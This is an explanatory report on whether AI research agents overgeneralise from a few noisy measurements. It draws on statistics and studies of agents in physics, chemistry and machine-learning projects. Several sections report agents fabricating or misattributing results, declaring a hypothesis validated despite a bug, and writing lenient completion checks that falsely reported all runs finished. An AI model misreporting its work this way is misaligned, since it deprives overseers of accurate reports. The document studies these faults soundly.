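# Do AI agents overgeneralise from a few noisy measurements?

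## What a few measurements can and cannot support

An experimental agent is a language model that runs experiments. It chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again, then writes up what it found. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, requires the system to choose the next step itself in at least one stage of the research, which excludes a chatbot that a person steers prompt by prompt. The actions may be lines of code in a machine-learning experiment, or commands to a robot arm, a microscope or a furnace. The write-up often contains general numerical rules, such as "output rises by 4% per degree", which the measurements may not support even if the agent ran every step competently.

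### From a request to a report

In one example from an MIT laboratory, Isogawa, Okabe and colleagues gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a diamond to study (*Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments*, 2026). The diamond contains nitrogen-vacancy centres, defects where a nitrogen atom sits beside an empty site in the crystal. Microwaves can drive a centre's electron spin, and laser light can read it out. The researchers asked the agent to find one centre aligned with the magnetic field, measure how long its spin keeps its phase (T2*), and decide whether nearby carbon-13 nuclei disturb it.

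The agent starts each turn of the loop with the project's notes and the latest data. It estimates the signal it should expect, writes down how it will interpret the result, and requests a measurement, choosing the range to scan, the spacing of the points, and the number of repetitions. Ordinary software checks the request against safety limits and operates the hardware. The agent then analyses the data with scripts it writes, records an interpretation, and either requests another measurement or concludes. The project software will not mark a project complete without a final report.

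This project took 18.9 hours. The first microwave scan failed, and the agent attributed this to lost tracking instead of reporting that the centre had no resonance. It searched the region again, rejected one candidate and accepted another. The phase measurements then showed a weak extra oscillation of the kind carbon-13 could cause. The agent varied the microwave frequency to see whether the oscillation moved as it should. It then added a different type of measurement that nobody had requested, and found a response close to the timing expected for carbon-13. It concluded that there was a T2* of about 2 to 3 microseconds and a "likely weak/moderate" carbon-13 signature.

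That wording is careful and covers only one centre. "Centres in this diamond keep their phase for 2 to 3 microseconds" would be a much broader claim. The agent received the same request in two further projects and again chose a centre itself. In one, it reported about 4 microseconds with no resolved carbon-13 coupling. In the other, it reported about 3 microseconds if a calibration offset existed. Someone who read only the first report could not have known how much the answer would change.

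### Runs, replicates and noise

Suppose an agent heats a powder to 60 °C and notes the reading of a gas sensor above it. This is a run, which is one execution of an experiment at chosen settings. A replicate is an independent repeat at the same settings, here with a fresh portion of powder heated from the start. Noise is the variation between readings that the chosen settings do not explain. A run made only once is unreplicated, and its noise cannot be estimated from its one reading. A regime is a range of conditions within which a system behaves in one way. For example, the powder might only dry below some temperature and decompose above it, which would make two regimes. A general claim is a statement about what happens beyond the runs made, and its scope is the set of conditions under which its author says it holds.

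A single run can be badly misleading, as an experiment with a scanning tunnelling microscope shows. This instrument images atoms by moving a very sharp metal tip across a surface. Operators reshape a bad tip with voltage pulses, without knowing beforehand whether a given pulse will help. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) let an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 do this work. It applied two pulses in succession, each of 5 volts for 1 millisecond. The first broke the tip up into a cluster of several points, and the second sharpened it. Taken alone, the first pulse would have suggested that these settings damage a tip, and the second that they sharpen it. The two pulses were not clean replicates despite their identical settings, because the second acted on a tip that the first had already changed.

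An agent can also collect a thousand readings without replicating anything, if they all come from one sample. Bell (2016), in *Replicates and repeats*, distinguishes biological replicates, which are distinct samples, from technical replicates, which are repeated measurements of one sample and show only the variation of the equipment and the protocol. Treating technical replicates as biological ones is called pseudoreplication, and Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, gives a worked example. A researcher measures two rats ten times each, from a population whose true mean is 50. Treating the twenty readings as independent gives a 95% interval from 32.9 to 40.2, which looks precise but excludes the true mean. Averaging each rat's readings first, and then using the two averages, gives an interval from −46.3 to 119.4. This second interval is correct,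 though too wide to be of much use, because the researcher has only two independent pieces of information about rats. More readings of the same two rats would narrow the first interval further but not the second.

*LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) shows the same gap between repeat readings of one sample and readings of different samples. Claude Opus 5.5 operated a robot arm and measured electrical conductivity. Two readings of one cell filled with a standard solution agreed to within 0.5%, but two gels that the agent poured from one batch measured 0.71 and 1.12 siemens per metre, a difference of more than half the lower value. Using 0.5% as the noise in gel conductivity would underestimate the difference between these gels by a factor of about a hundred. A gel that the researchers made by hand from the same recipe also measured 0.71, but three gels are too few to establish that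 1.12 is the outlier. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran each condition once.

An instrument may store several averages for one measurement, and in the data file these look like repeat measurements. In one of their tests, Isogawa and colleagues warned the models that stored averages in their set-up often reflect how the software tracks the centre, "not a strong independent repeatability test".

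### The standard error and the interval

*Statistical Techniques* (2019), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows how to calculate a 95% interval for a mean from n true replicates. The first step is to find the standard deviation s, which estimates the noise in one reading, by squaring each reading's distance from the mean, adding the squares, dividing by n − 1 and taking the square root. Dividing s by √n gives the standard error, which estimates the noise in the mean. The 95% interval is the mean ± t·s/√n, where t is a multiplier that depends on n − 1, the degrees of freedom. If experimenters repeated the whole process many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean.

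Say that three replicates of the powder experiment at 60 °C give readings of 10.2, 11.9 and 13.1. With the values of t that NIST (2015) tabulates, the results are:

| Readings used | Mean | s | s/√n | t | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.2, 11.9, 13.1 | 11.7 | 1.46 | 0.84 | 4.30 | ±3.6 |
| 10.2, 11.9 | 11.05 | 1.20 | 0.85 | 12.71 | ±10.8 |
| 10.2 | 10.2 | none | none | none | none |

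The standard errors in the first two rows are almost equal. Nearly all of the difference between ±3.6 and ±10.8 comes from t, which is large when the noise is estimated from very few readings. Two readings can fall close together by chance, even when the measurement is noisy. According to NIST, metrologists find that "a few measurements appear to be more precise than they really are", because large deviations are rare and a short series tends to miss them. With one reading, n − 1 is zero and the formula gives no result.

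A single run can be defensible, though, because the estimate of s need not come from the new readings. NIST allows s to be estimated from historical data, in which case the degrees of freedom are those of the historical data. If 31 earlier runs of the powder experiment had put s at 1.5, one new reading would have an interval of about ±3.1, slightly narrower than the interval from three replicates with no history. So an agent that runs a setting once is not necessarily overclaiming, but it needs an estimate of the noise from somewhere, and the process must not have changed since that estimate was made.

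The formula also assumes that the readings are a random, independent sample from a stable process. The interval applies only to the mean at 60 °C, on that sensor's scale.

### Three ways to claim too much

Overgeneralisation is a general claim whose scope, precision or named cause goes beyond what the data support.

A few measurements support claims, at most, about the conditions they cover. After runs at 40, 50 and 60 °C, the agent writes, "The reading rises with temperature." A better-supported claim is "The reading rose with temperature between 40 and 60 °C; no run tested other temperatures," because the powder may behave differently at 90 °C. Three single runs may not establish even that rise. The robot arm of Xu and colleagues provides a mild real case. In the third run of a pouring task, the agent measured about 0.8 g of water arriving after the arm had stopped pouring, and stored a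 rule to stop 0.8 g early. The rule worked in the fourth run. In the fifth, with a smaller target and the beaker turned another way, the agent revised it to 1.2 g. Single runs cannot show whether the new conditions or noise changed the number. The agent hit its targets in the fourth and fifth runs, so the rule was good enough for the job even though 0.8 g was not a fixed constant.

Negative conclusions can also be too broad. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports that the designers of *Station*, a research environment shared by many agents, wrote a prompt to ask agents whether they have dismissed an entire class of methods because of one specific run.

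The sentence "At 60 °C the reading is 11.73" is too precise for three replicates, which support "a mean of 11.7, with a 95% interval from 8.1 to 15.4". Its digits are correct, but it omits the uncertainty, which a reader needs to judge whether a later reading of 14 is surprising.

In the remaining kind of error, the agent names a cause or a substance that nobody identified, for example "Heating the powder to 60 °C releases carbon monoxide." If the sensor responds to several gases, the data support only "the sensor's reading rose on heating to 60 °C; no test has identified the gas". In the microscope experiments of Cheng and colleagues, the motor that moves the tip jammed, and an agent noticed the odd behaviour but wrongly attributed it to the tip having moved off the crystal onto the surrounding glue. People make this mistake too. The A-Lab at Berkeley, where robots make and test new materials,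 reported in 2023 that it had synthesised dozens of them. Sisson (2026) recounts in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that the journal later corrected the paper after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

An agent that repeats every measurement can still overgeneralise, because repeats only reduce the uncertainty from noise. Ten thousand runs at 60 °C would give a very precise mean at that temperature, but they wouldn't show what happens at 90 °C or which gas was present. A broader claim requires runs at new settings, and a claim about the cause requires a different kind of measurement.

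### Invented results are a different fault

An agent fabricates results when it reports runs that never took place. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) adds a related fault, misattribution, in which the agent did produce the number but reports it for the wrong experiment, metric or run. An agent can overgeneralise without doing either, because every figure in its write-up may match the raw data (the recorded readings and logs) while its conclusion still claims more than those figures support.

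A reviewer can detect a fabricated run by searching the logs and not finding it. An overgeneralisation is based on real runs, so the reviewer has to find them and judge what they support. Both checks need the logs, which are often missing. Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

Published counts often combine invented results with overstated ones. *Beyond fabrication* reports that about 80% of the cases inspected for MLR-Bench, a benchmark for research agents, had "fabricated or invalidated" results. That figure alone doesn't show how many of the agents had real data and overstated it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) has separate categories for invented metrics, noise mistaken for a breakthrough, conclusions without uncertainty bounds, and exaggerated findings.

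A single system can also show one of the two tendencies without the other. In two case studies of agents writing AI research papers, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found five instances of subordinate agents inventing or misrepresenting results. The supervising agent, which had been told to double-check, caught all five. Meanwhile, the claims in the drafts became more modest as the agents dropped their more marketable findings in favour of negative results.

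### A question that evidence can answer

Some agent has surely overgeneralised, so the useful questions are how often agents claim more than their data support, how this varies with the model and instructions, and how often people make the same mistake with the same data.

In a test by Isogawa and colleagues, how often models reported a signal that wasn't there depended heavily on the model and the prompt. The test gave three models 96 noisy microwave scans, 72 of which contained no resonance, and asked whether each one contained a resonance. When the prompt gave only the data and the pulse sequence, GPT-5.4 at the highest reasoning setting reported a resonance in 17% of its judgements on the empty scans, GPT-5.5 in 53% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 45%. When the prompt also described the apparatus and told the model to calculate the expected signal first, no model exceeded 4% at any reasoning setting.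 A single error rate for "AI agents" would therefore have little meaning here. All three models are older than the strongest ones in use in December 2026.

This evidence is indirect because the models judged single measurements and wrote no general rules. No human experts judged the same scans, but human baselines exist for some related errors. Lazic found pseudoreplication in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, and suspected it in a further 36% that reported too little to tell. Few studies have tested overgeneralisation directly by giving the same agent one, three or ten replicates of the same experiment and measuring how broad its claims become.

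## The case that agents claim more than their data support

People who hold this view think that an agent can run every step of an experiment correctly and get a result that holds at the settings it tried, but then state that result as a rule for settings it never tried. The agent may also explain the rule in a way that conflicts with the numbers in its own tables.

Eulig (2026), in *Position*, argues this most directly. Someone who trains a classifier can check it on fresh data from the same source, but a scientific rule has to hold in conditions that nobody has measured yet, so no such data exist. A correct explanation shows where the rule should stop working. An agent with a wrong explanation doesn't know where that limit is and will extend the rule past it. Re-checking the original settings won't reveal the error, because the result holds there. Eulig concludes that current agents are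 "reliable tools but unreliable scientific co-authors", at least for discovery in simulations.

### A detector problem with a known answer

Eulig tested agents on a problem from particle physics. Each agent received a simulator that sends a muon or an electron through glacial ice, past a single light detector, and records when each photon arrives. The light is mostly Cherenkov radiation, which a charged particle emits when it moves faster than light travels in the ice. The agent had to find out whether these arrival times can distinguish muons from electrons.

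A muon crosses the ice in a straight line and emits light at a fixed angle. Only a short stretch of the track sends light straight at the detector, so the first photons arrive in a sharp burst. A sparse tail follows, made up of photons that scattered in the ice and light from electrons the muon knocked loose. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds (ns).

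To separate the two, an agent needs an observable: a quantity that it computes from the raw readings and uses to draw a conclusion. One that works is the early-photon fraction, with a window W of about 1 ns:

early fraction = (photons that arrive less than W after the first one, counting the first) ÷ (all photons in the event)

A more obvious choice is the spread, the standard deviation of the arrival times within an event. Suppose four photons arrive at 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 ns. Their early fraction is 1 and their spread is about 0.35 ns. If a fifth photon arrives at 30 ns, the early fraction falls only to 0.8, but the spread jumps to about 13 ns. A few late photons can dominate the spread. When Eulig removed the latest 5% of photons from each event, the muons' average spread at 10 metres fell from 7.2 to 2.6 ns, while the early fraction hardly changed.

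At 10 metres from the particle's track, the early fraction was about 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons, and it was still much higher for muons at 20 metres. At 25 metres, only about four photons per event reached the detector, and the difference could not be distinguished from noise. The time spread was about the same for both particles at 10 metres, but 2 to 4 ns larger for muons at 20 and 25 metres. An agent that looked only at the 20-metre data could easily conclude that muons have the wider spread at every distance.

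Each run simulated 50 events with one particle at one distance, and the agent could make at most six runs. An agent that covered three distances for both particles had none left for replicates. It could still estimate the noise, because the 50 events in each run were independent.

Eulig collected 28 episodes using four prompts. Each episode ran from the prompt to the agent's final report. The last two columns give the number of episodes with what Eulig calls "correct answer, wrong mechanism".

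| Prompt | What the agent received | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The question and a free choice of distances between 10 and 25 metres | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| B | Fixed distances of 10, 20 and 25 metres, and five compulsory steps, including a section on what could be wrong | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| C | The same distances, the formula for the early fraction and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
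| D | The same distances and two background claims, one of them false | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| All | | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

### Right results with wrong explanations

An episode could count against an agent only if the agent proposed an observable and explained why it worked, which excluded agents that simply counted photons. The claimed result also had to reappear when Eulig re-ran the method on the agent's own data, at the distances the agent had presented as evidence. The explanation then failed if the agent's own data contradicted it, or if the agent phrased it as general ("across all d", where d is the distance) after testing only one or two regimes. An agent that limited its claim to what it had tested could still fail by naming a false cause.

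Three of the seven agents that failed did this. All three were Claude agents with the open-ended prompt, and each independently made the mistake of using the first 20–25% of the event's own time range instead of a fixed 1 ns window. At 10 metres, the fraction of photons in this early window was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, which the agents explained by saying that the electron's compact shower produces a sharper leading edge. The difference actually came from the number of photons. A typical electron event had 114 and a typical muon event 14, and when there are many photons, a few very late ones stretch the time range until its first quarter contains nearly all of them. With a fixed window, muons have the higher fraction in the same events. The agents had noticed that their signal faded with distance and limited their claims accordingly, but they had not tested the cause they named.

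The other four agents stated general rules about the spread that their own data contradicted. With prompt B, Gemini 2.5 Flash argued that electrons have the wider spread at every distance. In its data, electrons had the wider spread at 10 metres (5.68 ns, against 4.73 for muons), but muons had the wider spread at 20 metres (10.25 against 9.10) and 25 metres (8.84 against 6.61). With the same prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that the geometry of the light gives muons the wider spread. But in its data at 10 metres, the spread was 4.27 ns for muons and 5.98 for electrons, so the threshold it proposed for picking out muons there mostly picked out electrons.

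The remaining Gemini case, with prompt D, is less clear-cut. Flash found the wider spread in muons at 10 and 20 metres but in electrons at 25 metres. It reported the reversal, attributed it to "increased photon scattering", and still called the spread a robust indicator.

### Episode 19

The fourth over-general rule came from Claude Opus 4.6 in episode 19, which Eulig treats as the most compact example. Its prompt, prompt D, contained the claims that muons should have the wider spread, which is partly true, and that electrons should have the higher early fraction, which is false. All five Claude agents with this prompt calculated the early fraction, found it was higher for muons, and explicitly rejected the false claim.

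In episode 19 the agent then chose the spread as its main observable anyway. It wrote that the geometry of a muon's track produces a "10–15 ns intrinsic arrival-time spread". In its own data at 10 metres, the muons' spread was 6.73 ns and the electrons' was 6.52. The two were almost tied at the very distance where the geometric explanation predicts the largest gap. The agent also dismissed the early fraction because its direction was supposedly unreliable, although with a 1 ns window it had found this:

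| Distance | Early fraction, muons | Early fraction, electrons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.365 | 0.170 |
| 20 m | 0.365 | 0.200 |
| 25 m | 0.363 | 0.338 |

Muons are ahead in every row. The agent could reasonably have said that the early fraction is too noisy to use at 25 metres, but it objected to the direction instead.

Planting a false belief is a natural way to test whether an agent follows the evidence. This agent passed that test but then did not scrutinise an explanation of its own as closely.

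### How far the detector study goes

Noise in the spread measurement strengthens Eulig's argument. Across the episodes, the particle with the wider spread at 10 metres changed in 10 of 25 single runs, so an agent that bases a rule on the direction it sees in one run at that distance does little better than chance. The early fraction complicates the argument because it put muons ahead in every run at 10, 17 and 20 metres.

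But noise also affects the contradictions. Flash's reversal at 25 metres was a fluctuation. When Eulig pooled the runs, muons had the wider spread there. The agent's rule was therefore right at that distance, but the agent was wrong to invent a physical cause for noise. Gemini 2.5 Pro's contradiction at 10 metres comes from one run, and the pooled spreads at that distance are nearly equal. Its rule was still too broad, because nearly equal spreads don't show that muons spread more widely, but the single run exaggerates the contradiction.

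Prompt B produced no cases of the problem in five Claude episodes, but that does not show that the compulsory steps made the agents explain things better. Four of the five agents had given up on timing. Three of them counted photons instead and one used a statistical classifier, and none of the four attached an explanation that could turn out to be wrong. Prompt C is better evidence in the agents' favour. Given the right observable, all five Claude agents calculated it correctly and warned that it looked unreliable at 25 metres.

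Overclaiming was also a minority outcome. Of the 15 Claude agents that did not receive the answer, four overclaimed, three found a timing observable that works across the range, two proposed one that degrades with distance and said so, and six avoided timing.

Eulig claims only that the fault exists and does not estimate how common it is. Eulig alone classified the episodes, after the fact. The episodes come from a single simulator, with five per prompt for Claude and one per prompt for each Gemini model, and the Gemini models ran in different software from Claude. The simulation data are public, so anyone can check the classifications. The two checks that Eulig proposes take little effort to run, because the contradictions were in data the agents already had. All three models are much weaker than the strongest ones in use in December 2026.

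### Evidence that agents gathered and did not use

A much larger study, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), examined how agents reached their conclusions in more than 25,000 attempts at tasks in eight scientific domains. Some tasks mainly required the agent to carry out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation. Others required it to work out something hidden, such as which ions were in a solution, which molecule produced a set of spectra, or how the resistors in a closed circuit were connected. In one domain, the agents operated a real atomic force microscope. At the hardest level, they had to derive a mathematical relationship from their own measurements, which is very close to the kind of rule this report is about.

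The researchers sampled the traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent wrote and did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps as stating a hypothesis, testing it, gathering evidence, judging, updating a belief or committing to a conclusion. In a second pass, it linked the steps that depended on one another. The researchers then searched the resulting networks for fixed patterns. For example, if no later step used the colour from a flame test, that counted as ignored evidence. A hypothesis with no test designed for it counted as an untested claim.

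| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent ignored evidence it had gathered | 68% |
| The agent stated a claim without testing it | 53% |
| The agent revised a belief after a result refuted it | 26% |
| The agent brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

The share with untested claims rose to 63% in the domains where the agent had to infer something hidden, which are the tasks where testing matters most. Ignored evidence was most common in the procedural tasks (82%), where it may often be harmless because an agent that follows a recipe doesn't need to interpret every output.

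These figures support the general picture, but they are indirect evidence of overgeneralisation. An agent may state a hypothesis in passing, never test it and never mention it again. The percentages measure how many traces contain a pattern, so they do not show how often agents claimed too much in their final answers, or whether they would have claimed less with more replicates.

Ríos-García and colleagues also conclude that the model matters far more than the scaffold, the software that formats the prompts, passes on the agent's commands and returns the results. They compared three models in two scaffolds and fitted a statistical model to the success rates. The AI models' reasoning ability, measured with separate test questions, accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the fit explained. The domain and breadth of the task accounted for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

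That comparison measures success at the tasks, not what makes an agent ignore evidence or leave claims untested. All the labelled traces came from one of the two scaffolds, because only that one makes the agent write out its reasoning, so we can't tell from them whether the other would have changed the rates. Both scaffolds are also simple loops, so the result is weak evidence about more complex set-ups, such as one with a separate reviewer. It also does not show that instructions are unimportant. In the resonance test by Isogawa and colleagues, a fuller prompt removed most of the false reports.

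Ríos-García and colleagues gave the agent substantial help by starting it with part of the record of an earlier successful attempt. In one procedural domain, one or two good steps raised the success rate. In ion identification and molecular structure, it rose only when the agent received almost the whole solution.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the traces and was also one of the three models under study, which raises doubts about the labels. On 25 traces that people also labelled, its labels agreed with theirs 95.7% of the time, slightly more than the people agreed with one another (92.6%). This supports the individual labels, but 25 traces is a small sample. The age of the models is probably the bigger limitation. The other two were GPT-4o and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, and all three date from 2025 or earlier.

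### Broad conclusions from small experiments

Claude Opus 4.8 drew too broad a negative conclusion in one of the two projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. The researchers gave it the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each, and asked the papers' authors to review the results.

For one question, the agent had to design a detector that warns when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, is given a different kind of data. The agent tested some signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and wrote a paper with a negative conclusion. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, gave it 1 out of 6 and called the step from a few unsuccessful signals to the claim that no signal works "a huge leap, a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

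The agent's own final review contained almost the same criticism: "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage". But such reviews listed serious problems alongside many small ones, and the agent gave both similar weight. It mostly responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats. Running more experiments would have been better, and the agent had room to do so, since it finished with 59% of its model budget unused.

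This agent was sometimes careful. When a replication on a second model seemed to overturn its negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. The other project, on the personalities that language models adopt, drew nearly the opposite complaint. Its reviewer, David Africa, found the paper so "heavily hedged" that it was hard to see what the agent had done. The paper scored 2 out of 6.

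Two papers are too few to establish a rate. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, which could have made them harsher. The researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and saw nearly all the same failings. Those failings, such as giving up on ideas too early and poor judgement about what is publishable, overlap only partly with overgeneralisation.

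The case against agents sometimes includes experiments with a single seed. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training a model, such as its starting weights, so training again with a new seed is a replicate. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take a machine-learning idea to a paper with agents doing most of the work, and reports a single seed for one of them. More seeds would hardly have helped, because the agents had chosen a game so easy that the new method and the baseline both got near-perfect scores. The agent that evaluated the output reported that the experiment had not meaningfully tested the hypothesis, and the attempt ended there, so the unreplicated result never became a general claim.

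The clearer overclaims in these attempts had little to do with replication. In another attempt, an agent announced "Hypothesis successfully validated!" because the new method had matched the baseline, but the baseline was performing 95% below its published level and a bug had replaced the real rewards with zeros. In the one attempt that led to an accepted paper, the agents tested a way to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. A draft described the work as the "first ever comprehensive assessment" of the method, although it covered few datasets and only one version of it. People then edited the paper to tone down such claims.

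Trehan and Chopra acknowledge that their evidence is limited, since they observed the failures informally, without counting them, and followed only four ideas. Their agents used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025.

### Separating overgeneralisation from fabrication

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. Scientists, nearly all of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Each of nine agents then wrote a paper on every problem. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check.

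Not all of those 114 failures are overgeneralisations. Lee and colleagues sorted them into seven categories, and one paper can appear in several. The last column shows how each category relates to the distinction between invented and overstated results.

| Failure | Papers (of 135) | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| The paper and its code do not match | 90 | Misreported method |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 | Fabrication or misattribution |
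| False claims of completed work | 68 | Fabrication |
| Held-out data used in development | 23 | Faulty method |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 | May include overgeneralisation |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 | Misreported results |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 | Fabrication |

False claims of completed work fit the definition of fabrication even when the agent made them by mistake. Numbers that contradict the evidence are harder to classify. *Beyond fabrication* examined 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported ones were misattributions, meaning the number existed somewhere in the agent's files. A number missing from the files was not necessarily invented either, because the agent may have calculated it and not saved it.

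The benchmark has no category specifically for overgeneralisation. The closest, misleading comparisons or conclusions, covers 21 papers (16%), some of which may contain unfair comparisons rather than overly broad conclusions. But the judge used a fixed list of questions for each problem and could have missed sweeping conclusions that the questions didn't cover. The benchmark is therefore strong evidence that agents' papers misdescribe the work behind them, but weak evidence about how often their conclusions go beyond real data.

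The number of papers with misleading comparisons or conclusions varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 each had three, and the open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 had twelve between them. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had none, and they were the only agents with any papers that passed the whole integrity check. Of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers, 11 passed.

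However, GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it graded its own papers. When *Beyond fabrication* had Claude Opus 5.5 grade a sample of 30 papers with the same questions, Claude passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had. Both judges ranked the three groups of agents (OpenAI's, Anthropic's and the open-weight models) in the same order, so the ranking looks more reliable than the pass rates.

Lee and colleagues also read the logs of 64 attempts. In 58 of them, the agent had checked its own work too leniently, either by treating a limited check as proof that the whole task was complete or by accepting a result despite evidence against it. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, but took the list of runs from the launch script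 instead of the plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, but four planned runs had never started. The agent also relied on that check in later reviews.

In 34 of the 64 attempts, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but carried on without fixing it. GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method beat the baseline on one split of the data and lost to it on the full dataset. After many attempts to improve the method, it acknowledged that it had also missed its efficiency target and done worse on all three materials in the transfer test. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure because the agent stopped looking for a better method, but the agent reported the shortfalls in its paper.

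## How a result becomes a general statement in the write-up

An agent can analyse its runs correctly and still overclaim when it describes them. In the powder experiment, it could summarise the same analysis as "the reading rose with temperature over three runs" or "the reading rises with temperature". The second is shorter and sounds more like a finding, but it leaves out the number of runs.

### From "rose" to "rises"

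"The reading rises with temperature" is a generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category with no quantifier such as "some", "most" or "in three runs". Generics are ambiguous. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generics in science communication* that "people benefit from a Mediterranean diet" can refer to some, many or all people.

This ambiguity makes a generic hard to refute. One run in which the reading falls would refute "the reading rises in every run between 40 and 60 °C" but not "the reading rises with temperature", just as one child who dislikes sweets doesn't refute "children like sweets". The agent can treat the falling run as an exception, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did with the reversal at 25 metres in Eulig's detector study, and the sentence doesn't specify how many exceptions would make it false. Anyone testing such a claim first has to decide what scope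 the agent meant, and two readers may decide differently.

Researchers usually run experiments to support general claims, and generic statements are often fine. They are harmless when the evidence covers the conditions that readers will assume, but evidence from three runs rarely does.

### Summaries of finished papers

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often language models broaden a claim when summarising research. They collected 4,900 summaries from 10 models: 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full-length medical articles. The 200 abstracts came from four medical journals, including *The Lancet*, and four multidisciplinary ones, including *Nature*.

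Two researchers coded each original and each summary. They counted a text as "generalised" if any of its result claims was a generic, was in the present tense, or recommended an action. For example, one abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned results described as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" into advice that doctors should consider it. A third researcher recoded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and mostly agreed with the first two.

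The study's best-known figure, that the worst models overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases, is a net difference. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. Given a plain request to summarise all 100, ChatGPT-4o wrote 65 summaries that contained one. It broadened 48 abstracts and narrowed 3, a net difference of 45 percentage points. The table shows this difference for all ten models.

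| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31 | not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |
| Claude 2 | −1 | not tested |

Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Overall, it multiplied the odds by 1.9 (95% interval 1.1 to 3.3). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, without having tested it, that the models may behave like people told not to think of a pink elephant. A simpler possibility is that the instruction was to avoid introducing inaccuracies, with no mention of scope, and a model can change "did" to "does" without writing anything obviously false. Lowering the temperature, the setting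 that controls how random a model's wording is, had a larger effect. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of the 100 full-length articles with summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries contained generalised conclusions about as often as the articles did, but the odds of a model's summary containing one were 4.85 times the odds for an expert's. If the experts had generalised in 30% of their summaries, for example, that odds ratio would put the models at about 68%, a little over twice as often. The comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, with no Claude model. The experts were also writing for other specialists, and people writing for the public, such as university press officers, might have generalised more.

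Scientists often write this way too. Just over half of the 200 original abstracts contained a generalised conclusion, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in AI evaluation use results about particular models to make claims about AI in general. Models may have learned to do this from their training text.

Summaries coded as overgeneralisations can differ widely in how far they go beyond the data. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, calls Peters and Chin-Yee's study careful but recommends some scepticism about its conclusions, and points out how specific its definition of overgeneralisation is. The examples support this point. One abstract reported that, among adults with obesity, bariatric surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers. DeepSeek changed this to "is associated", which counts as an overgeneralisation even though the population is the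 same. LLaMA 3.3's summary of a diabetes trial overgeneralises much more. In the trial, two specific weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. LLaMA left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". Peters and Chin-Yee coded the two summaries the same way and did not judge whether the evidence supported either claim.

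The study is indirect evidence about experimental agents, because the models had no data of their own. They summarised finished texts in which the authors had already decided how broadly to state the results, whereas an agent that writes up its own runs has to decide this itself.

### Tests on newer models

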